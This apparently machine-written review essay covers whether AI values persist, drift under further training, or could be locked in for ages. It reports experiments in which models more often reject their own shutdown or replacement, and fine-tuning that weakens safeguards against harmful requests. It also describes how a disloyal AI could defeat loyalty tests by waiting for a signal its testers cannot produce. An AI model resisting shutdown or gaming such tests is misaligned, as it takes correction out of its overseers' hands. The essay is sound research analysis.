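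The same model, with fixed weights, wrote every version of a prompt, so some persistence is unsurprising. Stroganov also asked the five models that were still available about their values, without having them rewrite anything. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers.

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested self-revision under more pressure by placing 25 characters, from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a simulated desert where water was scarce. Claude Haiku 4.5 played all of them. Each character could revise a description of its values and moral boundaries, but could always see the original. Over nine runs, the characters added 111 boundaries, including 27 against self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

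In three shorter runs, only 8 of 75 characters revised their descriptions. The ruthless group gained two constraints that protect others in each of two runs, and the most helpful group gained none. The model's trained default might have influenced these revisions despite the assigned persona. Ng and colleagues have not yet run the comparison without personas that could test this, and they caution that showing a character both descriptions may have suggested that it should change. They also did not establish whether characters acted on their new boundaries.

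*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports that stated values affected what agents built. Agents running Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved a program over 15 sessions, keeping only their saved work and notes from one session to the next. Some had a statement of values that favoured openness, including bold changes, and others had one that favoured conservation, including proven methods. On a programming contest problem, all the openness agents ended up with more flexible search methods than any of the conservation agents used.

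The researchers then let agents edit their value statements between sessions. The average contest scores moved closer together:

| Starting values | Score with fixed values | Score when agents could edit them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Across all six starting conditions, including agents with no values, the gap between the highest and lowest average shrank to about a third of its original size. This looks like a common default overcoming different starting points, although the scores measure performance, and the edited statements also became longer and more specific to the task. A preference for proven methods may only be a view about how to write good programs. If so, an agent that changes it after seeing the results is simply learning how to achieve its goal.

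### What a model counts as itself

Omohundro expected rational agents to protect their goals. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that what a model protects depends partly on what it has learned to say it is. They retrained five models on statements about what the model is, such as its weights or its goal, without including any statements about what it wants. They then asked each model whether it would approve various changes to itself.

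| What the training said the model was | Proposed change | Increase in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Replace them and delete every copy | 45 |
| The running process | Stop it and start another | 52 |
| Its family of models | Delete the other versions and develop no more | 27 |
| Its goal | Replace the goal | 8 |
| Its preferences | Replace the preferences | 24 |

The models did not become more resistant to change in general. In 14 of 20 comparisons, they became less likely to reject proposals that affected something other than the trained "self". Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% if an unrelated model would. Hao and Ho gave such models control over a successor, which the models tended to build as a continuation of themselves. The models made all these choices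 in imagined situations, so the results may not predict what an agent would do with real control over its own weights.

### What happens when the weights change

Except for Hao and Ho's, these experiments did not change the models' weights, so they do not test whether values survive learning that does. They are also short. Fifteen half-hour coding sessions total less than eight hours, whereas psychologists have followed people for decades.

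The few retraining experiments are less reassuring. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that researchers trained models that already had safety training on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. The success rate of attempts to get the models to answer harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the models also did worse on tests of their values. People's values rarely change when they study a new subject.

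The damage was easy to prevent. When the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material, about one in twenty, the success rate of harmful requests stayed near 2%. This kind of correction stops drift from accumulating, but somebody outside the model has to keep the old examples and decide to use them.

How much a value weakens also depends on the subject of the new training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), compassion for animals survived further training on coding but weakened after training in some other areas. That result comes from a single small model.

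Earlier training can make values more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness during 5% of one stage of its training. When they later trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, it kept more of its good behaviour than a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The researchers have not yet isolated the reason.

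Models may also keep their values better when those values are consistent with each other. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes 64 versions of a model, each trained on a different set of six values. After researchers inserted messages that contradicted those values, versions with more coherent sets tended to keep to them better (correlation 0.43).

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that learn from their own experience. They became less safe over as many as 800 steps, even when the experience was harmless. Giving them experience of refusing dangerous requests helped, but they then refused too many harmless ones. *SEABench* (2026) argues that an earlier study, which compared self-evolving agents with unevolved ones, did not show that the agents' changes to themselves caused the failures.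 Chance or something else in the set-up might have caused them.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that drift is inevitable in a society of AI agents without outside feedback, because isolated systems tend towards disorder. It describes agents that first refused dangerous instructions and later went along with them, sometimes calling this "academic exploration". These examples show that such a society can lose its safeguards, but the argument from disorder does not establish that this is inevitable, since nothing in the physics of entropy implies that isolated agents will agree to dangerous plans. The argument also applies only without outside intervention, so it does not cover models whose makers keep retraining them on the original safety examples.

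## Could future technology make values permanent?

Experiments on today's AI systems provide little evidence about what could happen over centuries or longer. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, it will be feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any values their founders choose for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The paper does not argue that anyone will or should do this.

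### What lock-in means

They define a feature of society as locked in from a given moment if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are at all likely afterwards. *Global value lock-in* happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it is often hard to say who must be unable to change those features. For example, a dictator who has removed his own wish to step down could still step down tomorrow, but he almost certainly never will. His rule meets their definition of lock-in, but it is unclear whether it meets Ord's.

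Locked-in values can still change within limits. Founders could also lock in a procedure but not its results, for example by ensuring that elections continue no matter who wins.

### Storing values for a billion years

The founders would first have to record their values in enough detail. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could start it up and question it.

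The stored mind must also survive hardware faults. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden assumes that each bit, a stored 0 or 1, has a probability p of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day, a rate reported for ordinary computer memory. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets all three to the majority value once a day. It loses a bit only if at least two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

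3p² = 6.75 × 10⁻²²

A billion years contain about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance of ever losing a given bit is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in four billion. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million of them would still go wrong. Five copies solve this problem:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit ever goes wrong | Wrong bits in a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | About half |
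| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | Almost certainly none |

This protects against small, independent faults but not against an earthquake that destroys the computer. Finnveden therefore proposes five sites with five copies each, or 25 copies in all. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and engineers replace a lost site within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site always survives.

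This calculation also assumes that sites fail independently, but a single disaster could strike them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as the present one would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They expect machines to do much better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

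A commenter, Trammell, asked whether using 24 of every 25 units of storage for backups would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against its rivals. Finnveden replied that the burden would be large if this applied to all data, but small if it applied only to a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

### Change without error

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but running correctly can itself change a mind. An AI meant to protect democracy might study elections for a thousand years and come to prefer rule by experts, without any bit flipping by mistake. Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways to deal with this limit.

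The simplest safeguard is to put hard questions to a fresh copy of the original AI. But an institution that constantly reset all its systems could not act competently, because some work requires long experience. An AI doing research, for example, might need years to master a subject. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting it learn while copies that have spent much less time on the subject approve each new idea. The institution would also keep testing the researcher's loyalty in simulated situations.

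A disloyal system could defeat such tests by waiting for a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The institution could supervise any system that receives an unprecedented input, or use tools that reveal what the system is thinking. Nobody yet knows how well such tools would work on a human-level AI. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that resetting and testing minds could seriously wrong them if they have moral status.

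Voting among copies helps against random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a question, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if a misleading argument fools each copy 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than asking a single copy. Presenting the evidence to different copies in different orders may expose some misleading arguments, but it won't help if the argument is persuasive in every order.

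### How confident are they, and what would it cost?

Finnveden and colleagues are much more confident about storage than about minds.

| Step | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Preserving a detailed record of the values | The argument seems solid |
| Building AI that pursues those values | Somewhat less certain, but likely to be solvable with enough time and effort |
| Preventing drift as the AI learns | More likely than not |
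| Defending an institution that already dominates | The argument seems solid |
| Lasting millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
| Lasting a trillion years | More likely than not to be possible, leaving aside alien civilisations |

An institution might have to make large sacrifices to prevent drift. It could ban any line of thought that repeatedly made its AI systems disagree. It could go further and halt philosophy, or even technological progress, so that no unfamiliar situation ever arose. But a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

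Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that even a ban on philosophy would work. He imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument seems convincing because of a flaw in how all the civilisation's systems reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Wei Dai did not see how anyone could build a filter that reliably catches such arguments.

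Finnveden answered that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative", giving most AI systems narrow jobs and letting none of them do anything that looked like philosophy, though he added that this seemed a bad idea. Wei Dai also pointed out that using a new technology safely often requires answers to philosophical questions, so it may be impossible to stop philosophy and keep technology. He suggested asking how much value lock-in would sacrifice as well as whether it is feasible, because a method that lost 99% of the universe's potential value would be a poor form of protection.

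### Can an AI keep its values separate from what it learns?

Most of these precautions would be unnecessary if an AI's values were in a separate file that learning never changed. As Finnveden agreed in the discussion, the institution could then preserve the AI's goals just by protecting that file.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubted whether AI will have this structure. Today's language models support that doubt, since training on harmless chemistry material weakened the safeguards of some of them. But future designers might choose a different structure, especially if they cared more about stability than performance.

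A separate file might not be enough either. If it contained the instruction "preserve democracy", the AI would still rely on a learned idea of what democracy is. As its understanding of politics changed, the same instruction could lead it to act differently. This is a version of the problem de Blanc studied, in which a goal loses its meaning when an agent replaces its model of the world. The founders could store examples and explanations with the instruction, but the AI would have to interpret those too.

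### Longer lives, chosen values and growing control

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds several ways values could persist. One is very long life. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and his regime might have lasted indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan had earlier argued at Econlib (2005) that the great technological danger is anything that helps totalitarian states solve the problem of succession.

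Finnveden and colleagues mention a weakness in the Stalin example when they discuss copying human brains. People's goals are partly about themselves. A thousand copies of Stalin could share all his values and still fight each other, because each might want to be in charge. An AI designed to care about a constitution, regardless of who enforces it, would avoid this problem.

People might also deliberately make their own values permanent. With precise enough control over their minds, believers could make themselves permanently certain of their religion, and party members could make their loyalty irrevocable. MacAskill worries that social pressure might spread the practice beyond extremists. People could also choose some preferences that would make them resist later change, such as a wish to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey. Parents and governments might be able to choose the values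 of the people and AI systems they create, so a dictator could have subjects who sincerely approved of the regime.

MacAskill imagines a world government that could make its control permanent in stages. At first it can hold power for only ten years, but it uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 5% chance of failure, ten stages would cover about 10,000 years, with a 60% chance of success. Twenty-seven stages would cover more than a billion years, with a 25% chance. These odds require the government to get better at staying in power as fast as the stages lengthen. If its chance of losing power were instead 5% every decade, it would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years.

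### Would competition keep changing values?

Hanson points out that firms, nations and software can last indefinitely while their values change. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this. Unlike Hanson's examples, an institution made of software could revive its founders in their original state and ask them what to do. But this works only if the systems in charge would still consult the founders. If the values of all those systems have changed in the same way, they might leave the founders in storage.

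Hanson also denies that immortal beings would necessarily take over the world. He points out that until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. In a world of many competing immortals, some values would become more common and others rarer, even if no individual ever changed its values.

One reply is that a far-sighted agent can have any values and still compete well. An agent that wants to spend its life listening to music can first work as hard as its rivals, secure its position, and enjoy the music later. But an agent that cares what its successors value must spend resources checking them carefully, while one that accepts any powerful successor can skip the checks. Suppose the careful agents' resources grow by 2% a year and the careless agents' by 3%. If the careless agents start with 1% of all resources, they will have more than half within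 500 years.

A dominant institution could prevent this by stopping the careless agents from expanding. Finnveden and colleagues think it could remain in power because AI would do all its essential work and could watch everyone else. The institution might only need to keep others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space. They do not claim that such an institution will exist. One of them agreed, in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice.

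Lock-in might also happen without a single dominant power if defence is much easier than attack, because each power could then keep what it has. MacAskill thinks star systems could be this easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely. Faster-growing rivals might still claim more of the unsettled systems.

Hanson has mixed views about world government. *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that global governance may make the whole world system more likely to decay. In another post there, he predicts that a world government would probably over-reach, but warns that without outside threats it could more easily preserve itself even if it was harmful. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on the blog, he admits to having missed the most worrying possibility, a world government that is competent and has bad values. This possibility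 would hardly be worrying if such a government were bound to lose its values.

Even a competent world government might meet competitors from beyond Earth. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to encounter aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues also make an exception for aliens. The dispute is therefore about whether values could last for millions of years, still thousands of times longer than any written constitution has lasted.

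### Side effects that nobody controls

Some critics argue that a stored goal would make no difference in the long run, because the machinery that carries it out would have effects that nothing could contain. They have in mind AI that no longer needs people and can mine materials, build factories and replace its own parts. Their argument runs:

1. To control its effects on the world, such a system must detect them, predict where they will lead, compare them with its goals and correct them.
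2. Each of these steps is incomplete, because the world is far more complicated than any model of it.
3. Some of the uncorrected effects will happen to help the machinery maintain or reproduce itself.
4. Parts that have such effects will become more common, whatever goal the system has.
5. Machinery thrives in conditions that would kill living things, so the environment will eventually become lethal to people.

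The second step is true but does not imply the rest. The body's control of its temperature is also incomplete, yet its temperature usually stays within safe limits. To show that a value cannot stay within a limit, the critics need to show that the uncorrected effects add up faster than the system can respond. They recognise that the question is whether the system has at least as much control as it needs, but they have not published figures or a formal proof that answers it.

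The fourth step also requires variation for selection to act on. Finnveden and colleagues argue that error correction would practically eliminate copying mistakes, and that supervision could catch most of the differences that arise because systems learn different things. The critics reply that a system that removes every harmful variant it detects will be left with the ones it can't detect. Antibiotic resistance shows that this is a serious problem for any fixed method of detection, but it would not clearly defeat an institution that kept improving its methods and regularly replaced its machinery with copies of a tested design.

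### Engineering and power

Three of the questions are about engineering: whether learning must disturb an AI's values, whether supervisors could detect drift, and whether harmful side effects would accumulate. Researchers can investigate parts of them now, for instance by training a system on new material and measuring any change in its values. Whether one power will dominate depends instead on how quickly the leader in AI pulls ahead, whether weapons favour attack or defence, and what governments agree to.

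MacAskill thinks that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, even a small lead could become decisive. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that such an "intelligence explosion" will start within ten years. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also lists the possibility that competitors soon catch up with whoever first builds human-level AI.

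The engineering would be easier for a dominant institution than for one with rivals. A dominant institution could use slow, expensive and thoroughly tested AI, because it could forbid anyone to build something better. An institution with rivals would have to keep up with them, which might mean using new designs before it understood how those designs would change. Good engineering could also make dominance less necessary. MacAskill suggests that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.
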